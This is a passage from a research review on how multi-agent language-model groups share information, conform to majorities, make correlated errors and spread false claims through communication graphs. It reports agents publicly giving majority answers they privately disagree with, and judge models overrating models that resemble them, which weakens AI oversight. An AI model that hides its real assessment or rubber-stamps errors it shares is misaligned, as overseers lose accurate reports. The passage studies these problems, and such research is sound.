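The clearest evidence that agents fail mainly because they don't share what they know comes from a test in which Li and colleagues automatically added all of an agent's information to its first message. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could evidently combine the facts once they had them. Li and colleagues also tried adding an agent that summarized the discussion after each round. It could only repeat facts that had already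 been mentioned, and accuracy rose less, to 24.1% for GPT-4.1 and 71.3% for Gemini.

Agents can also keep quiet about their disagreement. Mansuri and colleagues measured this by asking each agent for its answer in public and, separately, in a query that promised to show the answer to no one. Their model of group discussion uses three rates:

- *c* is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority publicly gives the majority's answer anyway.
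- *a* is how often an agent that does so also adopts that answer in private.
- *γ* is the net rate at which agents that speak their minds move to the right answer after seeing dissent.

When nearly everyone is wrong, a small minority with the right answer grows only if open disagreement corrects agents faster than silence converts them, that is, if

(1 − *c*) × *γ* > *c* × *a*

which is the same as

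*c* < *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

If *γ* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.6, the group can recover only if agents hide their disagreement less than 25% of the time. If *a* falls to 0.2, the limit rises to 50%.

As the model predicts, groups further above their limit gained less from discussion. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. But forcing agents always to state their private answer increased the gain from discussion for only one of four language models, GPT-4o mini. Agents on the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private, and the requirement did not give them any facts they were missing.

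#### Not asking for it

Asking questions matters because an agent that knows a fact often cannot see why it is relevant. Agent 2 knows about the dam but not the height of the river. If agent 2 asked about the river, agent 1 would have a reason to mention its height, which had seemed unimportant.

In the HiddenBench discussions, agents on the best models pointed out when a fact was new to them ("Your point about the dam is new to me") and probed for missing information, while agents on weaker models tended to agree on East Town before the private facts came up. This comes from reading transcripts, so it does not show that the questions caused the better results. The agents also had no transactive memory, since nobody had told them who knew what, or even that there was anything to ask about.

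#### Not weighing it

People often fail to use a fact they learn after making up their minds. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* by having participants choose among three applicants for a professorship alone, without a group discussion. Some read one list of facts, stated a preference, and then received the two lists that colleagues would have held. Of these participants, 25% found the best applicant, compared with 78% of those who received all three lists at once, before stating a preference.

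In real groups of three, where members first chose alone and then talked, only one group in 15 (7%) got it right. Faulmüller and colleagues used the 25% figure to estimate how much of this failure would remain if every fact came out. If the majority decides, at least two of three members must be right, and the probability of that is

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 16%

If one member who is right can always persuade the others, it is

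1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%

So even under the more generous assumption, groups would fail about 42% of the time if members shared all the facts. These are rough estimates, because the 25% figure comes from four people out of 16.

Agents seem to have less trouble with this step, since they did well when Li and colleagues disclosed all the facts. But in that test they got the facts in the first round, before the group had settled on an answer. They may be less likely to use a decisive fact that comes up in the tenth round, because a majority has formed by then and agents often conform to majorities even when they have good evidence of their own.

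### Structuring the exchange

If agents mostly fail to bring facts up, a simple fix is to make them do so before they vote. The protocol that Li and colleagues tested has two stages:

1. **Exchange.** In each of two rounds, every agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong.
2. **Decide.** Each agent summarizes the strongest evidence and what is still uncertain, and then votes.

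The researchers tried it on the same 18 tasks as before:

| Model | Free discussion | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% |

The gains are probably smaller than they look, because the baseline scores are oddly low. In free discussion on much larger sets of HiddenBench tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 32.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 55.0% and Flash-Lite 39.4%. The protocol still beats those scores by a clear margin. But it is close to requiring full disclosure, since an agent with one private fact can share up to four facts. An agent with hundreds of pages of logs would have a harder time choosing what to share.

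Asking for a reason against the leading option may be just as useful. In the outage, if someone had asked for any reason to doubt the 13:05 start, the support agent would have had an obvious opening to mention 14:07.

#### Consilience: deciding when to keep talking

A fixed number of rounds can be too short for one discussion and too long for another. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that decides after each message whether the agents need to say more and, if so, what. Every agent first reports how likely it thinks each option is. The system averages these reports and measures how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, how long the discussion is, and whether the last message added evidence or repeated old points.

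It also checks for premature consensus, meaning that the group has become confident early on without much new evidence. The score is

*P* = *p* × (1 − *G*)

where *p* is the average probability of the leading option and *G*, from 0 to 1, is how much new evidence the last message contained. The score counts only if *p* is above 0.7, *G* is below 0.3, and the round number is less than the number of options plus two. Otherwise it is zero. Suppose the village leaders give East Town an average probability of 80% in round 3, just after a message that mostly repeated the offer of volunteers (*G* = 0.1). The score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A controller that looked only at confidence might end the discussion here, but Consilience continues it.

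The simplest version of the controller follows fixed rules:

| State of the discussion | Next step | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence is high but recent evidence is weak | Ask for evidence for or against the leading option | The agent that disagrees most with the group |
| Disagreement is high | Ask for the reasons behind it | The agent that disagrees most with the group |
| Messages are repetitive or uninformative | Ask for one new fact | The agent that has spoken least |
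| None of the above | Ask for brief, relevant evidence | The agent that has spoken least |
| After a minimum number of rounds, confidence is high, disagreement is low and consensus is not premature | Vote | All agents |

Before each step, the system tries every available step in a separate copy of the discussion and scores the results. It keeps the controller's choice if its score is close enough to the best, and otherwise replaces it. The allowed gap is set from earlier discussions so that the controller's choices pass with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee applies to the discussion score at a single step, not to whether the final answer is right. With four agents and four possible steps, the check takes at least 20 model calls (four messages and 16 reports of belief) to add one message.

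On HiddenBench, the rule-based controller averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order. It also scored 13 percentage points higher than agents that had all the facts but voted without discussion. Controllers that used a language model or a trained network to choose the next step scored slightly lower, at 77% to 80%.

The controller may not account for all of the jump from 26% to 83%. Consilience's prompts label the facts that only the agent receiving the prompt can see and tell it to share relevant evidence, while the standard HiddenBench prompts do neither. Babu and colleagues did not test fixed turns with the new prompts, so we don't know how much each change contributed. Their other tests suggest that the requests for facts help. Removing the general request to the quietest agent lowered accuracy by an average of 4.6 points, and removing the request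 for a new fact lowered it by 3.8. Removing the request to explain disagreement made no difference on average.

The best time to stop the discussion remains uncertain. In one test with the model Qwen3-8B, two versions that ran for nearly ten rounds were right 82.75% of the time, while one that stopped after about three rounds was right 64.5% of the time and one that stopped after about five was right 63% of the time. But on a second set of tasks, planning group trips, the most accurate version let a language model call the vote early. It scored 66.8%, compared with 49.8% for fixed turns.

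## Why copies of one model make the same mistakes

Pooling every fact does not help a group whose members all misread the facts in the same way. Copies of one model might do this if each overlooked the time zone in the server log. Researchers call this correlated error, meaning that agents are wrong on the same questions more often than they would be if their errors were independent. It matters because people often run several agents on one question and take the majority answer, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out.

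### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting a majority. It assumes that a group votes between two options, one of which is right. All voters are equally reliable, and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Their votes are independent, so whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether the others are. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with the probability approaching 100%.

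Suppose nine independent voters are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right when at least five of them are. Adding the probabilities of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine right votes gives

0.066 + 0.176 + 0.302 + 0.302 + 0.134 = 0.98

Now suppose that on half the questions all nine share one answer, which is still right 80% of the time. On those questions the group does no better than a single voter, so its overall accuracy is

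(0.5 × 0.98) + (0.5 × 0.80) = 0.89

The group's error rate rises from 2% to 11%, although each voter is as reliable as before.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call independence "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. In *Jury Theorems*, they also argue that independence and competence are in tension. Copies of one model illustrate this tension. If they answer separately, their answers to a given question can be independent, but the model will be competent on some questions and not on others. If it overlooks the time zone in 70% of its attempts at a question, one copy is wrong 70% of the time, and a majority of nine copies is wrong 90% of the time.

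Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found this pattern in 15 open-weight models that estimated quantities nobody could look up exactly. On a given question, the copies' answers scattered independently around the model's own average. But about 91% of the variation in error came from how far that average was from the truth, which averaging more copies cannot change. Using a team of 30 copies instead of a single agent reduced error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the answers had scattered around the truth. The models were fairly small and ran without extended reasoning, so the figures may differ for current frontier models.

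### How many independent judges a group is worth

A standard formula gives the effective number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Nine judges with *r* = 0.5 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent judges. The result cannot exceed 1/*r*, so a thousand such judges still count as fewer than two. For Fortuna and Bertalanič's 30 copies, *r* was about 0.91, and the copies counted as 1.1.

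The formula comes from the variance of an average. It assumes that the judges' errors have the same variance and that every pair of judges is equally correlated. The second assumption may matter little in practice. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated 2.18 effective votes for a panel of nine models with this formula and 2.16 with a method that allows unequal correlations.

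A bigger limitation is that the formula does not predict how often a majority is right. The nine voters who share an answer on half the questions have *r* = 0.5, so they count as 1.8 independent voters. But their majority is right 89% of the time, about as often as a majority of three independent voters (90%).

Correlations between pairs can also miss how errors combine in larger groups. Suppose three models answer four questions, and compare two cases:

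| Question | Who is wrong in case A | Who is wrong in case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | First model |
| 2 | First and second models | Second model |
| 3 | First and third models | Third model |
| 4 | Second and third models | All three models |

In both cases, each model gets half the questions wrong and the correlation between any two models' errors is zero, but the majority is right on one question in case A and three in case B. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that how often all the models fail together can't be worked out from correlations between pairs. That rate puts a firm limit on the accuracy of voting, because a vote can't pick the right answer if no model gave it.

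### Measurements of shared errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a second dataset with 349 models, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

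Work from 2026 finds similar results on other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence.

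Some of these pairs are ambiguous, so a shared "error" may be a reasonable reading that most people did not choose. But ambiguity probably doesn't fully explain the shared errors, because the nine models still counted as only 2.7 independent models on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of future events. The last figure in this table applies the formula to the reported correlation:

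| Study | Models | Correlation between errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model | 0.77 | 1.2 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3. Part of the 0.77 correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The human figure comes from other research, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.

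All 67 models in Chen's study got the same 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems wrong (5.2%), about 2.5 times the rate that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. The best model scored only 84%, which is low for 2026 models on a test of this kind, so strict automatic grading or mistakes in the answer key may account for some of these shared failures.

The format of the questions also greatly affects how often all the models fail together. On 79 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options, all the models got the same 10 questions wrong. A model can guess correctly from a list of options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often a whole group fails on the same question. However, a panel of language models graded the written answers and may have added shared errors of its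 own.

### Whether stronger models err more alike

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. In simplified form, their measure is

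(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models matched on 91% of questions, the score would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option. Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers.

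Hossain and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. The three frontier judges were right 92% of the time on average and had a correlation of 0.56, while the five small models were right 66% of the time and had a correlation of 0.20.

Wrong labels could produce part of this trend. Suppose 5% of the labels in a two-option test are wrong, and two strong models independently err on 3% of the questions. Both would score about 92%, and their measured errors would correlate at 0.59, mainly because the test marks both wrong on questions they answered correctly. For two weaker models that err on 35% of the questions, the same bad labels would produce a correlation of only 0.02. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed their results, but they tested this on the open-weight judges, where one would expect little effect.

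Stronger models probably err more alike on many standard tests, but the size of the effect is uncertain and it may not hold on every task. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reports a counterexample from 12 models tested on commonsense questions with a misleading cue. Failures overlapped most among the weaker open-weight models, and Claude Opus 4.7 resembled the others least.

### Judges that share a model's mistakes

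Correlated errors also weaken review, because a reviewer is unlikely to notice a mistake it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether the answers of 39 models were correct. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. More accurate models also tend to resemble a good judge more closely, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

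A judge model can overrate related models without recognizing or preferring them. Kim and colleagues describe a simpler mechanism, in which a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. In their data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge gives no credit for correct answers to questions it gets wrong.

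Both studies are observational and use models from 2025 or earlier. Goel and colleagues note that proving causation would require making a model less similar to another without making it worse, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

### Identical choices are weaker evidence

In August 2026, Anthropic reported several cases of agents behaving alike. When 30 agents on the same model started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself.

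According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their model, surrounding software and context, so agents that share all three act alike. The company expects more variety in real use, where contexts differ.

These cases are only indirect evidence of correlated error. There is no correct branch name, so 18 agents can choose the same one without making a mistake. Agents that share a default when many options are acceptable might still make different mistakes when only one answer is right. The closest case to shared error is the similar failures among agents with similar projects, but compilers may cause everyone the same trouble, and these agents were in contact, so they could have copied each other.

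Agents whose answers vary widely can still share an error. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, the spread of the copies' answers grew more than fourfold, but the teams' error changed by about 1% at most.

### What each source of difference buys

Random sampling adds little when a model usually gets a question wrong, as the temperature test shows. Kohli likewise found that raising the temperature left the effective number of judges at about 2.2. Sampling helps more when the model usually gets the question right.

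**Changing the prompt or role** has mixed results. Rewording Kohli's prompt or reversing the order of the labels made almost no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the effective number to 1.9. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each agent a different method for breaking down the estimate. Error fell by 4.6%, but the result was not significant after they corrected for testing several prompts.

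Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, compared roles and models directly. They used three small models and seven benchmarks, and counted how many agents it took to match a vote among 16 identical ones:

| Difference between agents | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any group size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 65.5% |
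| Different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different personas and models | 2 | 76.9% |

Personas, such as "careful logician", added only half a percentage point when all agents ran on one model, but more than five points when the models differed too. The baseline is an average over the three models, so the table does not show that a mixture beats the best single model. The figure of two agents also depends on how ties are settled, because two agents that disagree have no majority.

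Using a different model reduces shared error more reliably than using another copy of the same model. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, errors correlated at 0.91 between copies of one model and 0.59 between different models. Chen found error correlations of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy.

It seems to matter less whether the other model comes from a different family. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recommends that the models that monitor agents ideally come from a different family, because failures can strike many instances of one model at once. That is sensible, but the measured benefit over another model from the same family is often small. The table includes results from *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested 17 models on questions about images:

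| Study | Correlation within a family | Correlation between families |
|---|---|---|
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Chen, easier questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Combining models whose errors are less correlated improves accuracy modestly when the models are about equally good. Chen found that a mixture of three different models was, on average, 2.7 percentage points more accurate than three answers from the best single model. On open-ended mathematics, the advantage was 2 points and not statistically significant. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy cut error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used copies of one of those models.

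#### The cost of a weaker model

A weaker model can lower a group's accuracy even if its errors are completely independent. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and two others are right 70% of the time. The majority is right if the strong model and at least one weak model are right, or if both weak models are right and the strong one is wrong:

0.95 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.05 × 0.7² = 0.89

The strong model would do better alone, because the weak ones outvote it more often than they rescue it.

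In tests, mixing different models often failed to improve on using only the most accurate one. When Chen formed every group of three from 15 models, the majority vote scored on average 10 points below the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones. None of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. On questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

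Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. On general questions, this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the three frontier models from different companies (93.3%). But on safety questions, where the frontier models were only a little more accurate than the weaker ones, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

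To use only the best model, an organization has to know which one it is, and finding out requires test questions with known answers. Without them, using a mixture of models at least protects against relying entirely on a bad one. A weaker model can also be useful without an equal vote, since its disagreement can be a reason to recheck the evidence.

#### Other evidence

Giving agents different evidence may help more than any of these changes, but it is the least tested. In the studies above, all agents answered the same question from the same material. Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest that looking up specific facts for each question could reduce the shared error, but they did not test this.

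The argument for giving agents different sources to read is fairly strong in cases like the outage. Nine agents that read the same log can all overlook the same line, and a different model might overlook it too. The customer complaints have their own timestamps, in local time, so an agent that reads them can find the right time even if it is a copy of the log agent. This helps only if the agent reports what it found, which agents often fail to do in hidden-profile tasks, where each agent holds different information.

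## How the pattern of who reads whom changes the spread

False claims and corrections affect only the agents they reach. A communication graph shows the possible routes, with a point for each agent and an arrow from agent A to agent B if B reads A's output. In the outage, the coordinator is a hub because it reads the other four agents' output and they read what it writes in the incident notes. The deployment agent never reads the log agent's message, so it receives the false start time only because the coordinator copied that time into the notes.

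Researchers often compare hubs with one-way chains, in which each agent reads only the agent before it, and all-to-all groups, in which every agent reads all the others.

### The propagation model

Xie and colleagues, whose definitions of coverage and false consensus appear above, also propose an equation for how adoption changes from one round to the next. It resembles models of how infections spread, and it follows a single false claim. Besides *s*ᵢ(*t*), the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim at round *t*, it needs three things:

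- The communication graph shows which agents *i* reads.
- The transmission probability, *β*, is the chance that a message from one agent that has adopted the claim leads a reader to adopt it in the next round.
- The recovery rate, *δ*, is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, for example because it forgets the claim, corrects itself or checks a source.

The probability of adoption in the next round is

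*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) × *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × *f*ᵢ(*t*)

The first part covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it. The second covers an agent that did not hold it and adopts it now, which happens with probability

*f*ᵢ(*t*) = 1 − ∏ (1 − *β* × *s*ⱼ(*t*))

The symbol ∏ means the product of the terms for all agents *j* that *i* reads. Each term is the chance that one agent's message fails to pass on the claim, so the product is the chance that they all fail. If *β* is 0.37 and an agent reads two others that both hold the claim, the chance that neither message passes it on is 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.40, so the agent adopts the claim with probability 0.60.

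### Five agents that all read each other

For an all-to-all group of five, Xie and colleagues estimate *β* at 0.37 and *δ* at 0.025. If one agent starts with the error, then after one round each of the others has adopted it with probability 0.37, and the first agent still holds it with probability 0.975.

In the second round, each of the other four reads the first agent and three agents that may have picked up the error from it. The chance that all four messages fail is

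(1 − 0.37 × 0.975) × (1 − 0.37 × 0.37)³ = 0.639 × 0.643 = 0.411

The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 0.589, and the probability of adoption becomes

0.975 × 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.589 = 0.73

| Round | First agent | Each other agent | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 98% | 37% | 49% |
| 2 | 96% | 73% | 78% |
| 3 | 97% | 91% | 92% |

Most of the spread happens in the first two rounds. By the third, few agents are left to adopt the claim, so growth slows.

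### When an error starts to grow

The equation becomes simpler while hardly any agent holds the claim. The factor 1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*) is then close to 1, and the chance that at least one message succeeds is close to the sum of the chances for each message. Under these conditions, Xie and colleagues show that an error grows if

*β* × *ρ*(*A*) > *δ*

*A* is a matrix with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere, and *ρ*(*A*) is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Roughly, *ρ* is the factor by which the number of routes through the graph grows with each extra step, averaged over many steps.

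In a group of five where everyone reads everyone else, each message has four readers, so *ρ* is 4. With a hub and four workers, an error can spread from the hub to all four workers in one round, but in the next round each worker can pass it only to the hub. The number of routes the error can take therefore grows fourfold every two rounds, equivalent to doubling each round, so *ρ* is 2. In a ring where each agent reads only the agent before it, each message has one reader, so *ρ* is 1.

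For the all-to-all group, *β* × *ρ* is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, so the expected number of agents with the error at first grows by a factor of 1 − 0.025 + 1.48, or about 2.5, per round. Recovery alone can't prevent early growth, because even if every agent dropped the claim after each round (*δ* = 1), the expected number would still grow by a factor of 1.48.

The designers of such a group would have to cut links or make agents less likely to accept each other's claims. If each agent read only two others, *β* × *ρ* would fall to 0.74, and a recovery rate above 74% would prevent growth. That is about 30 times the fitted rate, *δ* = 0.025. At the fitted rate, even the one-way ring easily satisfies the growth condition, so removing some of the links would slow the error but not stop it.

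### An error can fill a chain that the condition calls safe

In a one-way chain, *ρ* is zero because every route ends, so the growth condition can never hold, however readily agents accept each other's claims. A false claim that starts with the first agent can still reach every later one. With the fitted *β* of 0.92, it reaches the fifth agent by the fourth round with probability 0.92⁴, or 72%. Coverage in the model rises from 20% to about 93% over those four rounds.

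Xie and colleagues define their chain as strictly one-way, so *ρ* is exactly zero in their experiment, and they measured final coverage of 92%. *ρ* is also zero in LangChain and MetaGPT, the two software frameworks they classify as chains, because later agents can read the work of several earlier ones but earlier agents never read the work of later ones.

The eigenvalue describes what happens over many rounds. In a chain, no message can bring the error back to the first agent once that agent has dropped it, so the error eventually fades from the whole chain. But at the fitted recovery rate of 0.005, the first agent's probability of holding the claim would take about 140 rounds to halve, far longer than most pipelines run. The eigenvalue condition is therefore misleading for pipelines, though it is useful for groups in which messages can return to their senders.

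The condition can also hold when an error spreads very little. When Xie and colleagues gave one hub framework a layer that traces and checks claims, final coverage fell from 80% to 18%, although *β* × *ρ* was still larger than *δ*. They call the condition a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor of risk, which seems right.

### What the fitted values show

Xie and colleagues estimated *β* and *δ* from groups of five agents that exchanged messages for five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement:

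| Arrangement | *β* | *δ* | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| All-to-all | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The fitted curves follow the observed ones closely, but this is a fairly easy test. The researchers chose two values per arrangement to match a curve with only four points after its start. They also gave every agent the same starting probability, equal to the group's average after the first round. In a chain, this places part of the error at the far end before the simulation begins.

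These trials tracked the spread of a random codeword. An agent counted as having adopted it if its output contained the exact string, which makes adoption easy to detect. However, an agent has no reason to doubt a codeword, so the near-zero recovery rates are unsurprising. The rates might be much higher for a false claim that an agent can check.

The chain with links back also ended with lower coverage than the plain chain. If *β* and *δ* stay the same, extra links can only increase adoption in the model, so the difference must come from chance or something the model leaves out.

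### Messages do not act independently

A more serious problem is that the fitted value of *β* ranges from 0.37 in the all-to-all group to 0.92 in the chain. Xie and colleagues interpret *β* as the agents' own susceptibility, separate from the effect of the graph, so it should be about the same in every arrangement. Someone who measured *β* in the chain and used it to predict the all-to-all group would expect each of the other agents to adopt the error with probability 0.92 after one round, not 0.37.

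One likely reason is that the equation gives each message an independent chance of success. With *β* = 0.37, the probability that at least one of four messages succeeds is then 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%. But an agent that rejects the first message because its own evidence contradicts it will probably reject the other three for the same reason, so the true figure might be close to 37%. The equation can fit such data only with a lower *β* in groups where agents read many messages. This explanation is tentative because the uniform starting values may also have distorted the estimates.

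The equation could instead underestimate the combined effect of several messages, because agents often hold out against a single dissenter but give in to a unanimous group.

The model also has no term for messages that contradict the claim, so an agent recovers at the same rate whether its neighbors all repeat the error or all report the truth. This omission probably matters, because Bellina and colleagues found that a few correct answers from others made AI models conform much less to a wrong majority. In the outage, the model would give the support agent's 14:07 message no effect, even if every agent read it.

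### Errors that start at a hub

Xie and colleagues also tested a plausible false claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved. They placed it in the first agent's instructions in six software frameworks, each with three or four agents. In five of the frameworks, every agent adopted the claim. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents had adopted it by the end. Some groups included an agent assigned to review the work, but this did not reliably help.

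Who read whom mostly affected when the claim spread. In chains, it advanced one agent at a time. In groups with a hub, the number of agents holding the claim jumped once the hub adopted it, and in all-to-all groups it reached everyone within about three messages. Agents tend to treat their instructions as authoritative, so an error in an ordinary message might spread less than one in their instructions.

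Where the error started made a much larger difference. The researchers compared errors that began at the hub with errors that began at a worker:

| Framework | Adoption when the error starts at the hub | Adoption when it starts at a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

This supports the advice to check a coordinator's claims more carefully than a worker's. It also conflicts with the propagation model. With the fitted *β* of 0.67 for hubs, the model predicts that an error starting at one worker reaches the hub with probability 0.67 in the first round, and that each of the other workers has adopted it with probability 0.78 by the third. The measured rates are far lower. Hubs apparently accept claims from workers much less readily than workers accept claims from hubs, but the model uses one *β* for both directions. The trials also used a different kind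 of claim from the codeword trials that *β* came from.

A hub can therefore filter out errors, but only if it checks what it receives. In the outage, the coordinator was the hub, and it copied the log agent's incorrect time into the notes without checking it.

### What "17.2 times" measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares arrangements of agents on real tasks, such as financial analysis, web research and software repair. It tests 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, with the same total reasoning budget for groups and single agents. Its best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with a coordinator.

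This does not mean that independent agents fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent. The single agents failed on 53% of tasks, so even a group that failed every task would fail less than twice as often. More generally, *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that a group of *n* agents can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent if the agents err independently and one surviving error is enough to make the group fail.

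The 17.2 is a "trace-level" measure. It estimates, from the text that agents produce during a run, how much extra work results from failures of coordination. Kim, Gu and colleagues also define a task-level measure, the group's failure rate divided by a single agent's, and put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The second row of this table calculates that ratio from their average success rates:

| | Single agent | Independent agents | All-to-all debate | Coordinator | Coordinator and peer messages |
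|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Failure rate relative to a single agent | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Trace-level error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |

The trace-level figure is also poor evidence about how false beliefs spread, because the independent agents never read each other's output and so could not adopt each other's errors. A final step joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote, so their mistakes survived unchecked. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the groups, such as efficiency, the amplification measure had no significant effect of its own on performance (*p* = 0.66).

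Kim, Gu and colleagues also counted types of error. Single agents left out an established fact that they needed in 16% to 25% of cases. The rate was 24% for groups of independent agents, 11% in all-to-all debate and 8% with a coordinator. Contradictions occurred in 12% to 19% of cases for single agents and 9% with a coordinator. Here, reading each other's work seems to have removed more errors than it spread. But coordination failed most often when agents had both a coordinator and peer messages, at 12%, compared with 2% for a coordinator alone.

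The best arrangement depended heavily on the task. With a coordinator, success on financial analysis rose from 35% to 63%, probably because agents could examine regulation, company filings and operations separately. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, success fell from 57% to 28% with a coordinator and to 17% with independent agents. These results reflect both the spread of errors and the division of work and budget, so they don't isolate the effect of the communication graph on false beliefs.

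### Larger groups

A larger group has more possible sources of error and more routes for errors to spread, but also more chances for someone to notice them. In the propagation model, *ρ* for an all-to-all group is the number of agents minus one, so errors should grow faster in larger groups if *β* stays the same. However, the fitted values suggest that *β* changes with group size.

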